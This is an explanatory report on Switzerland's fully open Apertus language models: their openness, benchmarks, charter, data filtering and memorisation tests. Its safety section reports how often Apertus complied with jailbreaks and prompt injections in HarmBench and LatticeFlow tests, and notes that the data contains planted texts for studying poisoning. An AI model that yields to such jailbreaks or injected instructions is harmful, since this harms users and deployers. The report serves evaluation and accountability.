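# The Swiss AI Initiative's case for fully open AI models

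## The Swiss AI Initiative and what it means by "fully open"

The Swiss AI Initiative is a public research programme that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes nearly everything that goes into them. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, launched it in December 2023. Its best-known product is Apertus (Latin for "open"), a family of models that people can download, run on their own machines, alter and build products on. The initiative's leaders argue that publishing a model's training data, code and guiding principles along with it makes the model easier to check and trust. A drawback of open release is that a model can't be recalled once people have copies of it.

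More than ten Swiss academic institutions support the initiative. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, which announced the first model in July 2025, counted over 800 researchers in it. They train their models at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, on Alps, a computer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips designed for such work. Much of the money comes from the ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich, EPFL and several other federal research centres, and is funding the initiative from 2025 to 2028. CSCS has contributed over 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), according to EPFL's *Apertus*, the release announcement for the first model. The project is mostly public, but the telecommunications company Swisscom is a strategic partner and has a commercial interest in the result because it offers Apertus to its business customers.

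Three researchers lead Apertus. Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich, is the technical lead. Martin Jaggi is a professor of machine learning at EPFL and sits on the initiative's steering committee. Antoine Bosselut heads EPFL's natural language processing laboratory and co-leads the initiative. The technical report for the latest version credits well over a hundred people.

### How developers make a language model

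A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers also call them parameters and measure a model's size by their number, so a "70B" model has 70 billion. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long and expensive first phase, it processes trillions of tokens and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next one. Post-training then uses far less data, mostly example conversations and ratings of answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training.

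To repeat all this, an outsider would need the code, the settings and the mixture of data used in each phase. The degree of openness depends on how much of this a developer releases.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service. They can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately, but the developer need not reveal its training texts or how the training went. A fully open model comes with the weights, the training code, documentation, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it.

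| Kind of model | Weights | Training data | Training code and recipe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | OpenAI's GPT |
| Open-weight | Published | Usually unpublished | Partly published, if at all | Meta's Llama |
| Fully open | Published | Published, or rebuildable from published scripts | Published | Apertus |

The everyday phrase "open source" blurs the difference between the last two rows. Most models that people call open are only open-weight, a complaint made in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report for Apertus 1.0 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The Apertus 1.0 release included the weights, source code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluation suites and scripts for reproducing the training data. *Apertus 1.5*, the report for the current version (Xu, Turki and colleagues,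 2026), defines "fully open" as having open weights, open data, open code, open recipes and open values. The last of these is unusual and refers to the Swiss AI Charter, since renamed the Apertus Charter, a published list of eleven principles that the team uses in post-training to shape how the model responds.

The post-training checkpoints show the practical difference between a fully open model and an open-weight one. Xu and colleagues published the 70B model after each stage of post-training, along with its average scores on their development tests. It scored 52.2% after the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, 55.3% after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and 61.2% after the last stage, which trains the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Someone who doubts that the last stage produced the larger gain can download the checkpoints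 from before and after it and run the tests. Developers of ordinary open-weight models often release only the finished version, so this kind of check may not be possible.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used up to 4,096 GPUs at once, and very few groups outside large companies and national computing centres could repeat the whole run. For almost everyone else, "reproducible" means being able to inspect the process and repeat parts of it.

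One part of the training also falls short of the project's own standard. To teach the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 its charter, Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to check each answer against the charter and write feedback. Outsiders can rerun this step with the same model, but they can't inspect Qwen's undisclosed training data, which indirectly shaped part of Apertus's "open values". The team had also tried having Apertus critique itself. That version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but lost roughly 3% on mathematics. The team chose Qwen, which seems a defensible trade.

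According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's page on the Hugging Face platform, users must accept the licence and an acceptable-use policy and provide a username and email address before they can download the files. Xu and colleagues say these requirements let the team record that users agreed to the policy and send them updates.

An outside assessment made within days of the release broadly supports the claim to full openness. The OSAI Index is an academic project that grades AI models on how much their makers disclose. In September 2025, its *Apertus* entry listed the base model's training data, the fine-tuning data, the weights at many stages and the training code as available and documented. The gaps it recorded were mostly in publication and packaging, such as the lack of a peer-reviewed paper. The team closed that gap in April 2026, when ACL, a leading conference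 on language processing, accepted the technical report.

Apertus is one of several fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models, which are probably the best known. EuroLLM covers European languages, Hugging Face publishes the small SmolLM models, and the K2 and Marin projects also release their data and code. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claimed that Apertus was the first fully open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. K2-V2 has since matched its parameter count.

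### The releases so far

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus 1.0 on 2 September 2025, the date of their joint press release, *Apertus* (2025). It came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English.

The training text spans 1,811 languages, but the model is not necessarily fluent in all of them. In its July 2025 announcement, EPFL first credited the model with "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, then later changed the word to "capability". Post-training, where a model learns to hold a conversation, covered 149 languages.

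Apertus Mini followed in June 2026. Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, an earlier version of the project's website, describes it as 16 small models that demonstrate two ways of shrinking a model. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantization stores each weight with less precision. Slides on the website of SAMS (2026) give the sizes as 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware.

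The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which runs the model as a free online service. The team continued pretraining the 1.0 models, with 2 trillion more tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion more for the 8B, bringing the totals to 17 and 19 trillion. The new models accept images and audio as well as text, but still answer only in text. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and have an optional thinking mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The technical report followed in October.

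On 20 November 2026, the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, still showed Apertus 1.5 as the newest version. The roadmap puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

### How capable the models are

The most common benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported that the 70B chat version of Apertus 1.0 answered 69.6% of them correctly. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, reached 87.5%. The comparison with Olmo 2 is more awkward for the project, because that model is also fully open and reached 77.9% with less than half as many parameters.

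The team made multilingual ability a priority, but the results are mixed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in their summary that Apertus was "rivalling or surpassing open-weight counterparts" on multilingual tests. The 70B base model did beat every other model they tried on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in several languages. But the chat version fell short on knowledge, scoring 62.7% on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, compared with 77.8% for Llama 3.3.

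Version 1.5 is clearly better. The table gives scores in percent from Xu and colleagues, who tested every model with thinking mode off. They also retested version 1.0 and got 70.1% on MMLU, compared with 69.6% in the first report, since small differences in set-up affect these scores.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B (fully open) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) |
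|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
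| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss regional knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

The scores for mathematics, programming and instruction following each rose by more than 20 points. Apertus is now close to the open-weight models at following instructions, and the 8B version even beats every model of its class that Xu and colleagues compared, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Apertus is weakest at hard science. The 70B model gets 32.1% on GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would yield 25%. Google's Gemma 4, with less than half the parameters, does better even on questions about Switzerland.

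Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, but their table suggests that full openness doesn't explain all of the gap between Apertus and the other models. K2-V2, which is fully open and the same size as Apertus, matches Llama 3.3 on MMLU and comes close on GPQA, though it does badly at following instructions. The differences among fully open models are larger with thinking mode on. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 27.9%, Olmo 3.1 80.0% and K2 Think V2 84.6%.

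So some of the shortfall must come from choices particular to Apertus, possibly including the limits on its training data. In Swissinfo's September 2026 article *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino firm that builds on Apertus, attributes "a slight quality gap" to the project's reliance on public data that meets copyright requirements. The large share of non-English text and a less developed post-training recipe may also contribute, but benchmark results alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor matters.

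A small test outside the laboratory had a similar result. The Zurich digital agency Liip put the same 20 questions to its chatbot for city residents, first using Apertus and then one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the average score, on a scale of one to six, rose from 4.40 with Apertus 1.0 to 4.70 with Apertus 1.5. Over the same upgrade cycle, the score with OpenAI's models rose from 4.90 to 5.15, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45. The comparison is imperfect because the Apertus chatbot used a different search component and, to save money, received half as much source text with each question.

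Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best US models when it launched. His estimate is a practitioner's judgement with no published calculation, but his firm likes Apertus and uses it with clients. The figures from Xu and colleagues make the estimate plausible. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, still beats the July 2026 version of Apertus on every row of the table above, though Apertus wins on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Schlag doesn't dispute that Apertus trails the leading companies' models. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", he said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the announcement of the new version. He described the aim as transparent AI that organisations can build on with confidence.

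## How the initiative's leaders argue for openness

Schlag, Jaggi and Bosselut have made their case in press releases, interviews and slides, and each stresses a different part of it.

Schlag makes the most developed argument for openness. In EPFL's July 2025 announcement, he called fully open models "necessary for advancing research about the risks and opportunities of AI". He added that they make it possible to use AI where a high degree of trust is needed, and that transparent processes help with regulatory compliance. He was more combative by spring 2026. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, his slides for an April talk, called current AI undemocratic, untrustworthy and unrepresentative. He complained that a few private companies, mostly American and Chinese, hold the power, that developers hide their data practices and use illegal data, and that open-weight models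 in particular neglect many languages and cultures.

In the same slides, Schlag gives five reasons to build models in Switzerland: legal duties of transparency, freedom to set research priorities, scientific integrity, control over deployment, and teaching. By scientific integrity, he means that science depends on open data and reproducible results; by control over deployment, that an organisation can run the model on its own machines, keep its data there and avoid dependence on one supplier. In a May version of the talk, he added a slide with the complaint that a few people decide "behind closed doors" how AI models behave.

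Jaggi talks more about values. In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m before the release of Apertus 1.5, he called Claude and ChatGPT "black boxes". He said that aligning AI with human values is still a major problem that needs public discussion and that individual companies shouldn't settle on their own.

Bosselut argues for openness in terms of access. In July 2025 he said the team wanted to let organisations build on open models for their own purposes. *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* (Herzog, 2025) reports that he described the project as a way of democratising AI, and gives the example of a school in Nigeria that can now develop lessons in a language most other models lack. "Democratising" here means that more people can use and adapt the technology, not that the public has a say in how the team builds it.

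Some of these benefits don't require full openness. Jaggi told ti&m that Apertus is no different from open-weight models in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. A local government that wants to keep its documents on its own servers could use Llama or Qwen. The case for also publishing the data and code has to rest on inspection, research, legal compliance and trust.

### The argument step by step

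None of the three has set the argument out as a chain, but their statements fit together in four steps.

1. Publication permits inspection. This step needs the training code, the checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild the data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that their release allows audits "at every step" of development. But nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so an auditor also needs search tools, storage, computing power, time and the skill to use them. The team has published research on indexing the training data and on tracing a model's outputs back to it, which should make such audits cheaper.

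2. Inspection finds faults and supports research. Researchers need the data as well as the checkpoints, so that they can connect what a model does with what it processed and when. The team prepared for this by planting certain texts in the training data, some for studying memorisation and some for studying data poisoning (the planting of text to corrupt a model), and then publishing them. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national AI programme, told Swissinfo that his group chose Apertus partly because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. For inspection to improve the model, though, someone has to fix the faults it turns up. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

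3. Published processes allow legal compliance. This step needs the data documentation and the filtering code, which let a regulator or copyright owner check what the team left out. The filters also have to work, because publishing an unlawful dataset wouldn't make it lawful. A closed developer could show its records to a regulator in confidence, so publication makes compliance easier to check but isn't the only way to achieve it.

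4. Together, these justify trust. This step needs all the published components, and it needs independent people who have actually examined them and told others what they found. The model in use must also be the one they examined. If a company has retrained Apertus for its own product, an audit of the original says only a limited amount about that product.

The leaders' argument is weakest where it moves from being able to inspect a model to trusting it. Ning Wang, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, explains why in *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). She considers transparency a precondition for accountability. She thinks it can expose political questions, such as whose languages and knowledge a model favours, but can't settle them. She wants continuous auditing, independent review boards and ways to preserve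 a model's values when others adapt it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues from the initiative set up a public page where users can report bad outputs. The page is useful for collecting complaints, but it doesn't commit anyone to a regular audit.

### The claim to comply with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, among other things, to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. The initiative and its supporters have made several claims about Apertus's compliance, some much stronger than others.

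The initiative's more cautious claims about legal compliance describe what the developers intended. In their September 2025 press release, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS wrote that the team had developed Apertus "with due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the transparency obligations of the EU AI Act. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that they designed their filtering to comply with the Act's data provisions.

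Schlag's 2026 slides go further, with a table that gives Apertus a tick for compliance with Article 53 and crosses to Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's models. The strongest claim is in SATW's *Compliant by design*, which describes Apertus as the only large language model "fully compatible" with the Act and lists Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, an adviser to the project, as its expert.

The evidence doesn't support "only". Schlag's ticks and crosses are the team's own assessment, not a regulator's ruling, and his table leaves out the models most likely to meet the same standard, Olmo and the other fully open models.

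In March 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, an outside research group in Dublin, scored the public summary of Apertus's training data. It gave the summary 87% for transparency and 84% for usefulness, but gave the section on general information only 48% for clarity. These are decent marks for one of the Act's requirements, though a good summary can't establish that the underlying data is lawful.

In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative described the model as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements" in a block on its website headed "Compliant at Scale". By 20 November it had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and removed the reference to the Act from that block, but it still listed the same three measures: respecting opt-outs, removing personal data and preventing memorisation.

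### What "safety" means here

In the statements above, the leaders talk about trust, responsibility and transparency, but they don't call Apertus safe. Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* reported in September 2025 that the team preferred a "safer and more accessible" system to the latest features, but those were the reporter's words. "Safety" could refer to at least six aims, and the leaders address some of them more than others.

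| Sense of "safety" | What it would require | Do the leaders address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful data | Training only on material the developer may use | Yes, with opt-outs and licence filters |
| Privacy | Keeping personal data out of the model and users' data out of others' hands | Yes, with data filters and local hosting |
| Reliability | Accurate answers and known limits | Partly, with testing, web search and human oversight |
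| Accountable values | Principles that outsiders can read and contest | Yes, with the Swiss AI Charter |
| National independence | The ability to build and run models without foreign providers | Yes, at length |
| Prevention of severe misuse | Stopping the model from helping with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack | Barely |

Jaggi's advice on reliability would apply to any model, open or closed. In the Qorus interview *Switzerland and AI* (2026), he said that AI does superhuman work in some areas and fails unexpectedly in others, so people should measure its abilities and limits carefully and keep humans involved.

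Schlag puts more weight on independence. In his May slides, he writes that whoever serves a model sees every query, and whoever trains it "decides its values and refusals". The concern about queries is a reason to host models locally, which requires only open weights. The concern about values is a better argument for Apertus in particular, because an organisation that downloads Qwen still starts with the behaviour Alibaba gave it.

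The leaders say least about severe misuse. When ti&m asked Jaggi how the team prevents abuse, he talked about hallucinations and values. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, pointed out that criminals can exploit the same abilities that help defenders against cyberattacks. Schlag's remark about research on "risks" comes closest to an answer, since open models help researchers study how misuse works. But studying misuse is different from preventing it, and none of the three leaders claims in these statements that openness prevents severe misuse.

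### The Swiss AI Charter

The Charter applies the leaders' argument to values. If companies shouldn't decide in private how AI behaves, one alternative is to publish the principles, ask people whether they agree with them, and show how they are used in training.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues drew on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and direct democracy. The resulting document is just over two pages long and has eleven articles, each with three to nine clauses. Some articles cover the quality of answers, such as using verified facts. Others cover preventing harm, handling conflicts between values, supporting group decisions and respecting privacy. Under Article 10, humans must keep "ultimate control and decision-making authority", and the AI must not seek power or try to preserve itself.

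To find out whether the public agreed, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich and the online survey platform Prolific. About 88% passed an attention check, leaving roughly 140. Respondents read each article and rated whether chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always" to "always not". The team reports average agreement of 97.3%. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article requiring the AI to educate people without giving licensed professional advice.

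The 97.3% figure excludes "neutral" and "unsure" answers. When those are included, about 91% of answers were favourable. If the 140 respondents were a random sample, the sampling error on any one question would be at most about eight percentage points, so the small sample size is unlikely to explain such lopsided support.

The sample wasn't random, though. People who sign up for online surveys or university experiments may differ from other residents, and 140 people are far too few to compare Switzerland's language groups. A proportionate sample of that size would include about a dozen Italian speakers and perhaps one Romansh speaker.

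The questions were also easy to agree with. Few people would object to an AI that prevents harm or communicates respectfully. Disagreements usually appear when principles conflict, for example when a user wants frank information that could hurt someone. Respondents were asked to rank the articles by importance, and they put knowledge and sound reasoning first. But the main survey didn't ask them to choose between rival charters or judge Apertus's answers. It shows that the people who took part broadly accept the principles, but not that Swiss residents would have written the same charter or would like the way the model applies it.

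The published figures have small inconsistencies too. The agreement rates for the eleven articles average 96.4%, not 97.3%. The smallest non-zero share in the table is 0.5%, but one person out of 140 would be 0.7%, so the number of respondents is unclear. Neither problem changes the overall result, but both illustrate the leaders' point about inspection, because anyone with the full table can find them in a few minutes.

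The team then used the Charter to grade answers for training Apertus 1.0. For prompts on controversial topics, they collected answers from several models, including ten per prompt from an earlier stage of Apertus. They gave Qwen3-32B, another of Alibaba's open-weight models, the full Charter and asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 9. Qwen3-32B then compared the five best answers in pairs.

A method called QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization) used these scores to train Apertus. The reward for an answer is the fraction of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher, so an answer that equals or beats eight of them gets 0.8. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

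Anyone can read the marking scheme and the instructions to the judge, which is much more than most developers offer. But the Charter guided the scoring only on controversial topics. For everything else, the team used a ready-made scoring model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on other people's preference data.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, is also a weak point. To test it, the team had the model make good answers progressively worse, then checked whether its scores fell accordingly. This shows that the model can recognise flaws it introduced itself, but it is poor evidence that Qwen interprets "neutrality" or "respect" as a Swiss resident would. Schlag's slides refer to a "diversity" of open-weight judges, which would reduce the dependence on one company's model, but the 1.0 report names only Qwen3-32B for this task.

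### Public, but who oversees it?

Schlag's complaint about a few people writing the rules for model behaviour behind closed doors applies in part to Apertus. The team publishes its principles, but a small group of researchers drafted them before the survey.

In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) raise a broader version of this objection. They want governments and public institutions to build AI, and they call Apertus the most advanced public model. But they point out that Swiss political institutions have little control over the project, even though public employees lead it with public money and intend the model for public administration. Citizens can expect more accountability from a public water or electricity company.

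The independence is deliberate. Sanders and Schneier interviewed Schlag in November 2025, and in their paraphrase, the scientists don't want to deal with the added complexity of political input or give up authority over their project.

A better argument for independence than convenience is that academic freedom offers some protection against political interference. A government with direct control over a chatbot's values could tilt its answers about a referendum or about the government itself. Full openness also lets a group that dislikes the Charter rewrite it and repeat the post-training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. This option is realistic only for people with technical skills and hardware, and a resident who gets an answer from a city chatbot has no comparable choice.

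The argument for independence is also stronger for engineering than for values. Voters have little reason to choose an optimiser, but they have a reasonable claim to influence how a publicly funded model handles moral and political disputes. Hernández-Cano and colleagues said in their 2025 report that the initiative planned to open the Charter to a "democratized process" with other institutions and communities. If that process gives outsiders real power to change the text, it would answer much of the objection without putting politicians in charge of the research.

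## What experiments, outside tests and use of Apertus show

Before they released Apertus, Jaggi, Bosselut and Schlag supervised an experiment on the leaders' claim that a developer can respect website owners' wishes and still train a good model.

### What respecting opt-outs costs

Website owners can ask AI crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developers honour these requests. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the filtered version.

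Across ten general tests, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5%, and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded articles from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

The filtered model's small lead means little because it comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they had learned too little for that test to measure lost knowledge well. Apertus 70B has almost 50 times as many parameters as these models and processed 150 times as much text. Fan and colleagues say the effect of filtering on larger models is still an open question.

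They did find losses in narrower areas. The filtered model was worse with facts from tables and lists, and with claims altered to mislead it. Performance in medicine also fell. When the researchers continued training a filtered model and added back medical pages from sites that had opted out, its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding back news or science pages had no consistent effect.

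These results suggest that opt-outs explain little of Apertus's shortfall on general tests. But the experiment compared two public versions of the collection, so it didn't test the effect of excluding data that was never public, such as books or archives that a company licenses privately. The results are therefore compatible with the view of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who told Swissinfo that being truly open-source rules out some data and that this affects performance.

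In January 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues downloaded the robots.txt files of the million English-language domains and the million other domains that supplied the most text for Apertus. If a site blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013, including crawls made before the block. This is stricter than the usual practice, which applies a block only from the day the owner sets it. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest.

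The filter still has gaps. The team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file it couldn't retrieve, and the filter doesn't cover owners who opted out after January 2025. It also filters by website, so it misses copies of the same text on other sites. In Fan and colleagues' data, the share of documents containing a 50-token match with New York Times articles fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

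### Keeping the model from reciting its training text

Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. Over many repetitions, it can learn a passage by heart. The Goldfish objective, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves a few tokens out of the penalty:

L = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token in a passage and P is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards the penalty and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

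Hernández-Cano and colleagues left about one token in 50 out of the penalty. Their software converts each 50-token window into a number between 0 and 1, and drops a token if its window's number is below 0.02. The same wording always gives the same number, so a passage has the same gaps each time it appears. With random gaps, the model would eventually learn every token from one repetition or another.

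The protection depends on how predictable the missing tokens are in a given text. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model has learned everything else perfectly and guesses each missing token correctly half the time, its chance of reciting the whole passage is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If it guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, the chance rises to 35%.

The team trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with and without the Goldfish objective. Goldfish kept recitation low at every size, though recitation rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated texts. Goldfish did not consistently lower scores on standard tests.

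To test Apertus itself, the team planted excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the finished models the start of each excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which measures the share of the original that reappears in the same order. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. When the 70B model chose words in its normal, slightly random way, excerpts it had never processed scored 0.175 and those it had processed 128 times scored 0.180. Longer prompts, up to 5,000 tokens, didn't produce the text either.

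The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 excerpts (0.2%), which scored 0.7 or more and all came from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. Copies on the web differ slightly in spacing and line breaks, and a difference of one token is enough to move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what is left out of another. The weakness still matters for copyright, because popular song lyrics and widely republished news stories probably have the same problem.

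The test also covers only word-for-word recall. A model could still repeat someone's personal details in different words.

This experiment makes a good case for full openness. The team published the planted excerpts, so an outsider can download the weights and repeat the test. With an ordinary open-weight model, the outsider wouldn't know which texts the model had been trained on or how often.

### The team's own safety tests

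Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran standard safety tests on Apertus 1.0. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, about subjects from chemical weapons to harassment. Some of its prompts are jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's refusals. BBQ tests for social bias, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises veiled hate speech. All figures are percentages.

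| Test | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B | Olmo 2 32B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, overall (lower is better) | 31.9 | 35.2 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 38.8 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench, direct requests (lower is better) | 10.3 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks (lower is better) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 8.5 | 41.6 | 10.1 |
| BBQ (higher is better) | 67.4 | 63.9 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
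| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 70.3 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Apertus 70B refuses most plain requests for harmful help but complies with more than a third of the jailbreaks tested. EuroLLM is also fully open and complies with far fewer, so openness doesn't explain the weakness. The team says it didn't try to make the model resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and it leaves that job to filters in the finished product. That priority is reasonable, but it makes a chatbot running Apertus without such filters easy to misuse.

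The results in other languages are more encouraging. On LinguaSafe, where lower scores are better, the 70B model scored 39.1 on crime-related prompts in English and between 38.1 and 44.0 in the other languages tested. Many models are noticeably less safe outside English. However, LinguaSafe covers only 12 languages, while Apertus's post-training included 149, and the team acknowledges this gap.

The team also checked by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation, claims about private individuals and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release.

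In another check, they had Qwen3-32B derive nine classes of harm from the Charter and write test prompts for each. They warn that this material is machine-generated and incomplete, and that it contains no legitimate requests, so it can't show whether the model refuses too much. They also report faults in existing safety tools, including an automatic checker that wrongly marked an answer as toxic. Small differences in the table may therefore mean little.

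### Tests by outsiders

LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, published on the day of the first release in September 2025, reports a much worse security result. Without added filters, Apertus rejected at most 21.2% of attacks, which included jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). With filters, it rejected up to 99%, while the quality of service for ordinary users stayed at 98.4%.

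LatticeFlow sells security assessments, and its article ends by inviting companies to get in touch, so it has an interest in showing that a bare model is risky and that the right safeguards fix it. The 99% is also the best result from several filters, some of them commercial products from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so it measures the filters more than Apertus. The 21.2% is harder to dismiss, though LatticeFlow considers it typical of open models. It is far below the 64% of human jailbreaks that Apertus 70B withstood in the team's HarmBench test, presumably because the attacks were different. Neither figure would reliably predict how Apertus handles a new attack.

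Tests like LatticeFlow's need only access to a running model, and LatticeFlow also compared Apertus with proprietary models. Ibrahim's December 2025 report on bias in Apertus needed only the same access, since anyone can look for bias by asking a chatbot questions. Apertus's published data becomes useful later, when a researcher wants to know which training texts the bias came from and whether removing them would help.

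Liip's test of its chatbot for Zurich residents is more practical because it includes questions from real users. Liip (2026) scored how closely each answer stuck to the city documents the system had found. Apertus 1.5 got 0.56 for this "faithfulness", barely up from 0.53 for version 1.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 0.84. The share of answers Liip rated good rose more, from 40% to 59%, compared with 87% for Luna.

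The Apertus chatbot's less favourable set-up, described earlier, explains part of the faithfulness gap. The scoring also penalises refusals, which became more common in version 1.5. When Liip asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.0 named the previous one. Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents didn't contain the name. That answer is better for a resident, but it got a lower score. Even so, Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that the company hadn't yet used Apertus in client projects.

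Liip tested Apertus through a hosting company, so it didn't need the training data or even a copy of the weights. Open weights did give it a choice of host, including the Swiss provider Infomaniak, but Liip paid about four times as much per token for Apertus as for Luna.

The clearest outside audit of the project's documentation is the AI Accountability Lab's grading of its training-data summaries, which uses the method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The lab gave the Apertus 1.0 summary overall scores of 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. (The 87% and 84% in the previous section are scores for one category, the document itself.) It called the summary a role model and praised the team for engaging with the criticism.

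The next summary scored much lower. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it 54.2% (C) for transparency and 61.0% (C+) for usefulness. The team declared that it used web crawlers but gave no details about them, and that section got 2.35% for transparency. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers' summaries got a C for transparency, so Apertus fell from the top to about average.

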